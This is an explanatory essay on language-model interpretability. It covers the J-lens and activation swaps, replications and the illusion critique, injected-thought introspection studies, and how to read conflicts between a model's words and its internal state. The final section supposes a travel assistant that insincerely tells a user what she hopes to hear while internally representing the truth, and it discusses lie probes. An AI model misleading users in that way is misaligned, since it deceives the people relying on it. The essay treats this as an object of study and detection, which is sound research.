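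The readouts are easy to reproduce on a small scale. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article published on Hugging Face, applies two of the lenses to Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight model with 34 layers, as it reads "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" tops the J-lens readout at layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The article reports no swap of its own on Gemma, so these results confirm that the lens can decode the concept in another model but don't establish whether that model uses it.

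### What belongs to the J-space

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions. Together, these vectors may be able to produce any activation, so a "J-space" containing everything they could produce might exclude nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that exactly equal a combination of at most *k* J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. Each choice of *k* vectors gives a cone of activations, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

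The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set, and the remainder is the rest of the activation. The usual limit is 25 vectors because, in the middle layers, beyond a median of about 25, each further vector improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is still somewhat arbitrary. "Space" is a slightly misleading name, since the same numbers in the residual stream carry both the J-space component and the remainder.

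### A swap worked by hand

Take a residual stream with only three numbers, in which

*v*(spider) = (1, 0, 0), *v*(ant) = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and *h* = (2.3, 0.4, 3).

To find out how much of each concept *h* contains, start with the second number. Only "ant" contributes to it, so 0.8 times the amount of "ant" must equal 0.4, and the amount is 0.5. That much "ant" contributes 0.3 to the first number, which leaves 2 for "spider". Neither vector contributes to the third number. So

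*h* = 2*v*(spider) + 0.5*v*(ant) + (0, 0, 3).

Exchanging the amounts gives

0.5*v*(spider) + 2*v*(ant) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.7, 1.6, 3).

The activation now contains as much "ant" as it previously contained "spider", and the third number is still 3.

With thousands of dimensions, a computer does the same thing using a matrix *V* whose two columns are the concept vectors. The pseudoinverse of *V*, written *V*⁺, recovers the two amounts as *c* = *V*⁺*h*. If σ exchanges them, the new activation is

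*h*′ = *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*).

In the example, σ(*c*) − *c* is (−1.5, 1.5), so the swap adds (−0.6, 1.2, 0).

The pseudoinverse is needed because the vectors overlap. A simpler method would multiply *h* by each concept's vector, number by number, and add up the results. That gives 2.3 for "spider" and 1.7 for "ant", because each measurement also includes part of the other concept. Swapping these measurements would produce (2.06, 0.88, 3), which still contains 1.4 of "spider" and only 1.1 of "ant".

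Gurnee and colleagues make the swap at every token position and across a band of layers. A single swap might not last, because a later layer could recompute "spider" from the mention of webs.

### Rhymes, choices and sums

Some of the most persuasive results come from tasks in which the swapped word is neither the answer nor closely related to it. Sonnet 4.5 completed the couplet about the soldier with "Prepared to face the coming fight". After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" for "light" in the model's internal representations, the line ended in "morning light". Merely making the model more likely to say "light" would not explain why the word before it changed from "coming" to "morning", but the change makes sense if the model was choosing its words to suit a planned ending.

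In another test, the prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, ending in A. One version said that the latest outcome had made the model happy, and the other said it had made the model sad. Both told the model to consider repeating or switching its choice and then answer with a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version and "switch" and "change" in the sad one, although both versions mentioned both strategies. Swapping these representations between the versions changed the answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Since the word "switch" has no particular connection with the letter B, it leads to B only if the model takes into account that the last choice was A.

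An arithmetic prompt gives even stronger evidence. To complete "(4+17)*2+7=", a model can work out 21, then 42, then 49, and the lens shows those numbers in that order. When the researchers swapped 42 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they swapped 21 for 63, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The same number produced different answers depending on which step it replaced, so it can't have carried a fixed answer with it. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" also gave 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. Swapping 4 or 17 had almost no effect, which suggests that the model does the first addition outside the J-space.

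A few examples could succeed by chance, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran swaps on 50 two-hop questions with known intermediates. They chose each replacement intermediate at random from the same category, and counted a swap as successful only if the model's top answer changed to the one that fitted the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

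### One country, several questions

Gurnee and colleagues also ran the test that Evans's generality constraint suggests for a concept of France. They gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of", and made the same swap each time, replacing the model's representation of "France" with that of "China". The answers changed to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Because the prompts mention France, this experiment tests flexible use more than unspoken content. Similar swaps can change which language a model says a passage is in, or what it reports having thought of.

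The full experiment had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words), with four items and four questions in each. Testing each ordered pair of items on each question gave 192 trials. The swap produced the right new answer on 76 of them, or 40 per cent. It worked on 42 of the 48 trials with countries, less often for months, rarely for animals, and on none of the 48 trials with number words.

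When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, though the new answer often rose in the ranking. The failed swaps seem to have pushed the model in the right direction, but too weakly. Doubling the amount subtracted and added raised the number of successful swaps to 101.

Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps mostly failed where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. The model may have been working with those concepts outside the J-space, or representing them along directions that the J-lens vectors don't match. But the swap formula also guarantees some such pattern, because it moves the activation in proportion to the difference between the amounts of the two concepts. If there is little "seven" to exchange, the swap changes the activation only slightly, and we should expect little effect. The failures with number words are therefore weak evidence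 that the model lacks flexible concepts of small numbers. The results for 21 and 42 also count against a blanket claim that numbers stay out of the J-space.

The country results are encouraging but incomplete by Evans's standard. Capitals, languages and continents are the facts about countries that appear most often in training texts, and a model could have learned to handle each of them separately using a shared label for the country. A harder test would be to define a new property, such as being "rivered", and see whether the same swap also changed the model's answer about that property.

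### Could the swap be changing the answer directly?

The "spider" vector may contain a trace of "8", so swapping in "ant" might work by bringing in some "6" as well. If so, the swap should take effect at the same depth as a direct swap of "8" for "6". Gurnee and colleagues compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number.

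A second control tests whether the J-space component in particular produces the effect, or whether any representation of the intermediate would. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, the researchers built a probe for the intermediate without using the lens. The probe for China, for example, would be the average activation over prompts that implied China through different clues and contained different questions about it, minus the average over all the intermediates. They then split each probe into its J-space component, which typically held only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, and the remainder.

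| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| Single J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space component of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the intermediate's J-space amounts held fixed | 6% |

The remainder still has a success rate of 28 per cent, but it seems to work mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, rather than through a separate route to the answer. In the last row, the researchers held the amounts of the intermediate's own J-lens vectors at their values from an ordinary run, and this removed most of the remainder's effect. The control did not hold the whole J-space fixed, so it doesn't rule out an influence that passes through other J-space concepts.

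Two-hop questions give stronger evidence that the model uses a representation than experiments in which the model names the swapped concept. The J-lens picks directions for their influence on the output, so it is unsurprising that swapping them changes which concept the model names. In the two-hop experiment, however, the model answers "6", although the lens picks the "spider" direction for its tendency to make the model say "spider".

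### Nanda's rival explanations

The timing control also bears on two simpler accounts of the two-hop results that Nanda considers. His example is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". Perhaps the model never goes from champagne to France and from France to Paris. It might instead work out in parallel that the subject is something French and that the question wants a capital, and add the two together. If the directions are related by

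*v*(Paris) = *v*(France) + *v*(capital) and *v*(Beijing) = *v*(China) + *v*(capital),

then swapping "France" for "China" turns "Paris" into "Beijing" by simple addition. The model would not have looked up a fact about China at all.

The other account needs even less structure. If the vectors for "France" and "Paris" merely point in similar directions, swapping the country also roughly swaps the city.

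Nanda thinks neither account is likely to explain the Claude results. If either were right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate, but swapping the intermediate worked much better in the layers where the model seems to be between the two steps. The addition account also has trouble with questions that have the same answer for many things. If France plus "continent" and Germany plus "continent" both equalled Europe exactly, France and Germany would have to be the same vector. A looser version could avoid this problem, because the right answer needs only the highest score, not a perfect match. But even that version can't explain the sum in which 63 led to 70 at one step and 133 at another.

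Nanda himself finds the rhyme, the repeat-or-switch choice and the arithmetic hard to explain in any other way. He accepts that models have a "cognitive space" where they store intermediate results, and thinks the J-space approximates it.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model weaker than the Claude models, using 25 prompts instead of a thousand. Nanda says they replicated the core claims. They got good results on prompts with typing errors and on multilingual prompts, where both reading and swapping the English intermediate worked. Swaps also changed what the model named when asked to pick something, though the effect was weak.

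The experiments that most directly test silent reasoning had weaker results. Swapping the intermediate on two-hop questions seemed at first to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer turned out to work better throughout. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are related by simple addition. If so, the account he rejects for Claude may be correct for some of Qwen's answers. The rhyme and arithmetic experiments failed, and he attributes this to possible mistakes by the experimenters or to Qwen's lesser abilities.

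So the replication supports the lens as a method more than it supports the claim that models in general reason through unspoken intermediates. Gurnee and colleagues do cite a partial precedent for two-hop questions by Li and colleagues, who used the logit lens to find the intermediate and redirected the answer by intervening on it. Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, so other groups can test harder questions on larger open models.

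Nanda's group also found that when Qwen processed an ambiguous sentence, the readout included Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", which are single tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. The Claude experiments had not shown this. Given the prompt "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat," Qwen normally explained the pun, but when the group steered against the Chinese tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. The researchers chose the printed examples by hand and call the finding preliminary, but in a broader check, this steering also made Qwen worse at interpreting ambiguous sentences.

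### Can a swap create the effect it seems to discover?

A successful swap shows that changing the activations changes the output, but it doesn't show that the model was relying on the same part of the activations before the swap. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Nanda called this problem an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

Adding a third coordinate to the toy museum network shows how the illusion can arise. As before, the network stores *z* in *h*₁ and *h*₂, where *z* is +1 if the museum is open and −1 if it is closed. The new coordinate, *h*₃, is always 0 in ordinary use. The network prints "open" if *h*₁ + 2*h*₃ is positive and "closed" if it is negative. The output never depends on *h*₂, and in ordinary use *h*₁ alone determines it.

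Suppose a researcher picks the direction (0, 1, 1), which mixes the ignored coordinate with the dormant one. An open museum gives (1, 1, 0) and a closed one gives (−1, −1, 0). Replacing the open activation's component along this direction with the closed one's adds (0, −1, −1), giving (1, 0, −1). Since 1 + 2 × (−1) is negative, the network prints "closed". The swap changed the answer as intended without changing *h*₁. It did so by moving information from the ignored coordinate into the dormant one, which the network doesn't normally use.

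In *A Reply to Makelov et al.* (2024), Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers explanations that everyone would accept. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions.

The danger is greatest when researchers search for whichever direction makes an intervention succeed. J-lens vectors are safer because Gurnee and colleagues computed them from general text, not from the two-hop questions. But a J-lens vector could still include a dormant part, because a slope measures what would happen if the activation moved in some direction, whether or not it ever does. Ablation helps because it only removes something. If removing the intermediate makes a model get two-hop questions wrong, the model was probably relying on it.

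*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), by Denis Sutter and colleagues, shows that if researchers may use arbitrarily complicated functions to match a network's activations to the steps of an algorithm, they can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. Successful interventions would then be no evidence that the network uses that algorithm. J-lens swaps avoid this problem because they are linear and leave little room for adjustment, but their value as evidence therefore depends on the linear representation hypothesis being true, at least for the concepts in question.

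### States that the model never enters

Some evidence suggests that straight directions are a poor fit for certain representations. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions matched the distribution. They call the model's implicit estimate of the distribution a "belief", a much less demanding notion than the philosophical ones. As they raised the distribution's average from 300 to 700, the model's activations moved along a curve.

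They then tried to shift the model's estimate from 300 to 500 by steering in a straight line towards 700. The predictions averaged 500, but they were far too spread out. The straight line had left the curve, much as a straight line from London to Tokyo passes underground. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to what it should have been.

Sarfati and colleagues did not test J-lens swaps, and an ordinary swap is gentler than this kind of steering in one respect, because it uses only amounts already in the activation. A swap at double strength goes beyond those amounts. In the worked example, it would leave −1 of "spider" and 3.5 of "ant", and the J-space does not allow negative amounts. The rise from 76 successes to 101 is therefore weaker evidence than the original 76.

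Even at normal strength, a swap produces an unusual mixture, because most of a concept's representation lies outside the J-space and the swap leaves nearly all of that part unchanged. The activation may then contain "ant" along one direction and plenty of spider-related information along others, a combination that no ordinary text would produce. The specific answers are reassuring, because a confused model would be unlikely to name the right capital, language and continent. Still, on the most cautious reading, a swap shows only what a model can do with a representation. To show that the model does the same in ordinary use, researchers also need to find the representation in an ordinary run, at the layers where the swap works.

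### Longer words and whole thoughts

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it has none for a concept whose name takes several tokens. When the unstated intermediate was "photosynthesis", the best it could show was "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for such cases. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stopped just before the word, and averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages. After adjusting for what the activations have in common, this gives a direction for each word, however many tokens it contains.

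One question described a composer by two of his ballets and asked for his nationality. The model answered "Russian", but after the researchers replaced the Tchaikovsky template with the Beethoven one, it answered "German". The reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping "tch" and "beeth", the tokens that begin the two names, produced neither change. Over 112 pairs of concepts, J-lens swaps became much less successful as the names got longer, while template swaps did not. So at least some J-lens swaps fail because of the lens's vocabulary, not the model's reasoning. But the template lens, like the tuned lens, sometimes shows the answer too early, which makes it a less reliable guide to the intermediate steps.

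The lens yields only separate words, so none of these swaps exchanges a whole proposition. Suppose a readout from the travel assistant included "museum", "café", "Monday", "open" and "closed", and swapping "open" with "closed" changed the day it recommended. The model would evidently be using those concepts, but the readout would not show which of the two places it represented as closed. To find that out, researchers would need to change what the model represents about the museum without changing what it represents about the café.

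## Can a model report and control what it represents?

Suppose a user asks the travel assistant why it moved the museum visit to Tuesday, and it replies, "I took the museum to be closed on Mondays." The reply may be correct without being evidence about the assistant, since many museums close on Mondays and the user could have guessed the same reason. A swap could show that the assistant used its representation of the closure to plan the week, but not that the same representation produced the explanation.

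### What a self-report needs besides accuracy

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets three conditions besides accuracy for a self-report to count as introspective. First, the report must be grounded, meaning that the state it describes causes it, so a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a transformer only because its developers trained it to say so is accurate but not grounded. Second, the state must influence the report through processes inside the model. A model that concludes something is wrong by rereading its own strange answers doesn't meet this condition, because it relies on evidence any reader could use. Third, the model must register that it is in the state before it says so. If a researcher strengthens a model's representation of "love" while it is saying what it is thinking about, the model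 may begin "I am thinking about" out of habit, then write "love" only because that has become the most likely next word, without having registered the state first.

A report can fail to be grounded without anyone noticing. In the toy museum network, which stores the same bit in *h*₁ and *h*₂, a reporter that was supposed to state *h*₁ but read *h*₂ would be right every time. Only changing *h*₁ alone would expose the fault. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real models and called it causal bypass. The researchers fine-tuned models to report how active one of their own neurons was. On ordinary text, the reports tracked the true values closely. But when the researchers overwrote the activation with a random value, reports about neurons in later layers mostly failed to track the new value. Including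 overwritten values in the training fixed most of the problem.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) require more than a causal link between a model's internal state and its report. They also require privileged access, meaning that the report depends on something nobody could work out from the input alone, and a second-order state, which is a representation of one of the model's other representations. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector grew too long would have the causal link, but it wouldn't monitor anything as a state of its own.

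This is a reasonable standard for introspection, but reportability in Stich's or Block's sense requires less. If someone asks a tourist whether she believes the museum is closed, she normally thinks about the museum, not her own mind. If her belief leads her to answer that the museum is closed, she has reported the belief's content. Some experiments on models test for this kind of reporting, and others test whether a model can tell that it is in a particular state.

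### Injected thoughts

Lindsey told models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. To make a vector for "dust", he recorded a model's activations at the end of the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He added this vector to the model's activations from just before the question to the end of the reply. He counted a trial as a success only if the model coherently claimed to notice a thought, identified it correctly, and made the claim before mentioning the word.

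Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model now several generations old, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. The vector might have made the model more likely to talk about dust, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey tested this by telling the model it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and it still detected injections on 18 per cent of 50 trials.

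Most trials failed. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model replied that it detected nothing but also that the ocean remained calm. Successful replies included details that the experiment could not check, such as that the thought felt "overly intense". The model also did worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the injection.

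Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness experiment, in which people defended choices they had never made. He inserted the word "bread" as the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model then called it an accident. But when he also injected "bread" into the model's activations before that reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Its judgement about whether it had meant the word depended at least partly on its earlier internal state, so planting a false state could mislead it.

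### Noticing without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injected-thought experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layers, Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 54 per cent of coherent replies and Llama in 32 per cent. Neither model claimed to detect one in the few dozen trials without an injection. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14 per cent of replies, and Llama in at most 13 per cent. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" three-quarters of the time. If it had partly identified the injected concept, we would expect wrong answers closer in meaning, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They attribute the correct guesses to the injection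 itself, which makes a model more likely to mention the concept anyway.

The absence of false alarms is limited evidence because it covers only trials without an injection. At one of the settings where Qwen did well, injections also led it to say yes 29 per cent of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so a general bias towards saying yes doesn't explain the whole effect.

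In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only while it processed the first turn of a conversation. They removed the injection before asking about it, so the answer had to depend on what the model had stored. With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the injection raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. But a larger Llama model did worse with the document than without it. Although the Qwen model's internal activity never indicated "cats" or "bread", it often indicated the right concept from a list of nine, which seems to be evidence that the model detects more than the presence of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the stored trace may simply make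 a concept's name more likely, without the model recognising an injection.

In the Qwen model, "yes" was also much stronger a few layers before the end than in the final output. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a possible cause in Gemma 3 27B, where some internal features respond to injections by suppressing others that produce a default "no". Removing a direction associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 per cent. Training a model to deny having thoughts may therefore make it worse at reporting states it can detect, and its denials are weak evidence that it has nothing to report.

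It is less clear what these models detect. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often classified these trials as injections. They still could not reliably tell the prompted trials from the injected ones when the researchers offered manipulation of the text as a third option.

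Even locating an injection correctly may require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B to identify that sentence. The released base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, was right 89.6 per cent of the time. Early in training, the model's answers were no better than guessing, but a linear probe on its activations was right 98.3 per cent of the time. A probe also beat chance on a network with random weights (37.2 per cent, against 11.1 per cent for guessing). The injection was four times as long as a typical activation vector, and it left a trace that spread to later tokens even in an untrained network. Learning to put that trace into words is an achievement, but it may not help a model report a belief about a museum.

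### A silent choice

Injected thoughts are foreign to the model, so states it produces itself are worth examining. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in the model's internal representations, it said "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, similar swaps reliably moved the new item up the model's ranking of possible answers, though it had started outside the top ten.

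The model's answer reports a silent choice only if the model chose before it had to answer. The reading comes from the token immediately before the name, where a model that had not chosen until then would also have its answer ready. The swap covered every token position, so it doesn't show when the model chose either. Swapping only at earlier positions would test this better.

Gurnee and colleagues came closer with a version of the injected-thought test in which they began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought. Without an injection, the model's most likely next word was "elephant". The claim was false because nothing had been injected. The answer resembles "apple", but the J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the question, so the choice of animal may have had an internal source. When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for "lightning"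 into the user's turn, the model named lightning as the subject of the thought. In most trials, it named the injected concept at the appropriate point in the reply and not before.

The researchers then tested whether any representation of a concept would have the same effect. They made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space part, built from 16 J-lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance. In the silent-choice test, swapping the J-space parts brought the new item into the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 88 per cent for pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainders did so on 5 per cent of trials, and on none when the researchers held the relevant J-space amounts fixed. In the injection test, holding those amounts fixed nearly eliminated the remainder's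 effect.

The researchers scaled every change to the same size, so the 59 per cent result shows that the J-space part points in an effective direction, but not that it would have this effect at its natural size.

### How much follows from the way the lens is built?

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some connection between the J-lens and the model's reports is expected "by construction", because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output.

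The remainder's failure is partly built in too. Take a concept vector *c* = (0.25, 0.97) and suppose that its J-space part uses only *v*(Rugby) = (1, 0). The nearest point to *c* along that direction is (0.25, 0), which has about 6 per cent of *c*'s squared length. The remainder is *r* = (0, 0.97), and

*v*(Rugby) · *r* = 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.97 = 0.

The same holds in thousands of dimensions, because the line from a vector to the nearest point in the J-space is at right angles to every J-lens vector used to build that point. So if "Rugby" is one of the 16 vectors used, *v*(Rugby) · *r* is zero. This product is also the lens's estimate of how much adding the remainder *r* raises the score of "Rugby", so the remainder should not, to a first approximation and on average, make the model more likely to say it.

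This argument applies to small changes averaged over many prompts, whereas the experiments made large changes in particular ones. The remainder could still have produced the report by a route that the average misses. Holding the J-space amounts fixed was meant to rule out indirect effects, but the researchers fixed them at every layer, including the last few, where the J-lens vector for "Rugby" is close to the direction that scores the word for output. Fixing its amount there would suppress the word whatever route the report had taken.

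The two-hop swaps avoid most of this circularity because the answer is not the swapped word. The timing in the lightning test is also informative, since a mere urge to say "lightning" could have produced the word anywhere in the reply. The percentages from the silent-choice test add less evidence than the gap between 59% and 5% suggests.

### Thinking of oranges while copying a sentence

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model's copy didn't mention fruit, but in the middle of "crookedly", the top J-lens reading was "orange" across a range of layers, and "thinking" and "imagery" also appeared. In the last few layers, the top reading changed to "edly", the token the model was about to write.

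In later tests, merely mentioning a concept could raise it in the lens almost as much as an instruction to focus on it. The citrus reading may therefore come more from the word "citrus" than from the model's control over its representations. A second task is harder to explain this way. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Neither number was in the instruction, so the model must have done the calculation while copying the sentence.

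A model that can control what it represents should also be able to suppress a concept. A concept the model was told to ignore appeared in the lens much less often than one it was told to think about, but more often than one nobody had mentioned. Telling the model "don't think about" the concept suppressed it less than telling it to ignore it. Lindsey had found a similar pattern in older Claude models, using different vectors for the concepts. People who try not to think of a white bear have the same trouble. Anthropic adds that "damn" and "failure" often appeared alongside the forbidden concept, as if the model had noticed its lapse. But those words also fit any text about failing to follow an instruction, so the readings alone don't show that the model was monitoring itself.

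Someone who cannot stop thinking about something may still be able to keep it from affecting what they do. The blindsight patient in Persaud and Cowey's experiment could not do this with stimuli in the blind part of his visual field. The copying task is a weak test of this ability, because fruit is irrelevant to spelling "crookedly". A better test would ask the model to ignore a concept that would otherwise change its answer.

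### Describing the wrong method

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, reports that a model adds numbers by one method but describes a different one when asked how it did so. Lindsey cites this as a failure of self-report. A model trained on many explanations of addition can repeat one without drawing on anything about its own computation.

The J-lens results suggest why a model might be better at reporting a sum than the method it used. In the arithmetic swaps, the result of 4 + 17 appeared in the J-space, although the addition itself seemed to happen elsewhere. If a model can report what is in its J-space, it could say that it reached 21 without having access to how it did so. Most adults can similarly give the answer to 4 + 17 without knowing how they reached it. A model that gives a wrong account of its method is therefore confabulating, but its report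 of the result can still be correct.

Other studies compare what a model says about itself with what an outsider could work out. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence mixed. In one positive result, Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. But as Singh and colleagues note, the first model may have succeeded by simulating its own response, which would not require it to represent its own states.

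Song and colleagues got a negative result when they asked models about their knowledge of language, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it gave to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) summarises this as showing that a model's apparent advantage in describing itself came largely from similarity between models. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that when some models seem to report their sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choices are, their answers follow the style of the text they have just written, which anyone can read, rather than the setting itself.

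Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test that seemed to involve a model's internals directly. Earlier researchers had computed labels from a Llama model's activations, shown the model some labelled sentences, and found that it could label new sentences. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input alone, and these did at least as well as the model. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

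These results are compatible with self-access in some cases. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible on certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable. A user who asks an assistant for its reasons can't easily tell whether the question is one of the favourable cases.

### Talk of experience

Models sometimes describe their own experience, and these descriptions depend on the J-space too. Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness, and ablated the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token in a band of middle layers. The models still wrote fluently about their own processing, but more flatly and mechanically. Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. Without the ablation, "thinking" was among Sonnet 4.5's top ten J-lens readings at 58 per cent of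 the positions and layers checked, and "feeling" at 17 per cent.

The researchers also asked the models to describe what a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years. The same ablation made these descriptions read like logs of events, even though the model had invented the person and had no experience of theirs to consult. The simplest explanation is that the J-space helps a model write about experience, whether it is describing itself or someone else. The change in the models' self-descriptions therefore doesn't show that the original descriptions were true, or that the ablation removed an experience or the model's access to one.

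The result is equally likely whether or not a model's descriptions of itself are true, so it shouldn't change anyone's confidence in them. For example, someone who lost the words for feelings would describe both herself and other people more flatly, without necessarily feeling any less. To support the self-reports, researchers would need to change a particular state in the model and find that its description of itself changed to match while its descriptions of other people stayed the same.

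*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) comes closer to this kind of test by injecting a representation of pain into a model, although calling the state "pain" does not establish that it hurts. The injected state changed the model's behaviour and could still be decoded at the point where its answer formed. The model could also learn to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in matched controls, with one exception, where the excess was 2.2 percentage points. This shows that a state can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its answers to direct questions, even when the model could learn to name it.

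### Translating activations into sentences

Researchers can train another model to describe a model's activations instead of asking the model about itself. An activation oracle takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. A natural-language autoencoder has two parts, one that describes an activation in words and one that is trained to rebuild the activation from that description. Either could in principle produce a full sentence, such as "the museum is closed on Mondays but the café is open", where the J-lens would give a list of five words.

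A tool that has learned what models usually represent can produce a fluent, plausible description that doesn't reflect the activation it was given. The oracle's output might describe a travel assistant as thinking about closing days simply because the conversation is about museums. Researchers can check for this by comparing the oracle with a system that sees only the conversation, as Singh and colleagues did with their classifiers. They can also adapt Tang and colleagues' method by changing the activation while keeping the conversation the same. If they swap what the activation represents about the museum and the café, the output should now describe the museum as open and the café as closed.

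An autoencoder has a built-in check, since leaving important information out of the description would make the activation harder to rebuild. But an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the description means what it appears to mean. The two parts could use words in a way that differs from their ordinary meaning, or the description could repeat enough of the conversation for the second part to reconstruct the activation from that.

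Even a faithful translation would be the tool's report, not the assistant's. Like a successful probe, it would show that the information was decodable, but not that the assistant used it or could have reported it. Researchers could, however, use an autoencoder to test whether the assistant used the information. They could change "closed" to "open" in the sentence about the museum, rebuild the activation from the edited sentence, put it back into the assistant and see whether the assistant moves the visit to Monday.

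## When a model's words conflict with its internal state, which is its belief?

If editing the travel assistant's activations moved the museum visit to Monday, we would know that the assistant had been using a representation of the museum's Monday closure to plan the trip. If it had also told the user that the museum opens on Mondays, its answer would conflict with that representation. The assistant might have believed the museum was closed and lied, but the same conflict can arise in other ways.

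### Five explanations of a mismatch

The assistant may be insincere, telling the user what she hopes to hear while representing the museum as closed. It may be playing a role, perhaps because its developer told it to speak as a guide from 1995, when the museum was open every day. If nobody has tested the state by editing it, the researchers may have misread the activations. The assistant may store the right hours but fail to retrieve them when it answers. Or it may hold two inconsistent states, one guiding its answers and the other its plans, and so have no single belief about whether the museum opens on Mondays.

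| Explanation | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The answer is insincere | The answer changes with the assistant's reasons to mislead, while the internal state stays the same |
| The assistant is playing a part | The answer changes when the user asks the assistant to speak as itself, even if its other incentives stay the same |
| The decoder is wrong | Changing the state leaves the assistant's answers and plans as they were, or a probe trained on different examples gives a different reading |
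| The assistant failed to retrieve the fact | A reworded question or more time to reason brings out the right answer, whatever the user hopes to hear |
| There is no single belief | Each state reliably guides some behaviour, and no goal explains when the assistant relies on which |

The decoder needs checking first, because the other explanations apply only if its reading is right. Von Klinski and colleagues tested earlier truth and lie probes for three kinds of misleading correlation. Every earlier probe failed at least one test, though their new probe held up.

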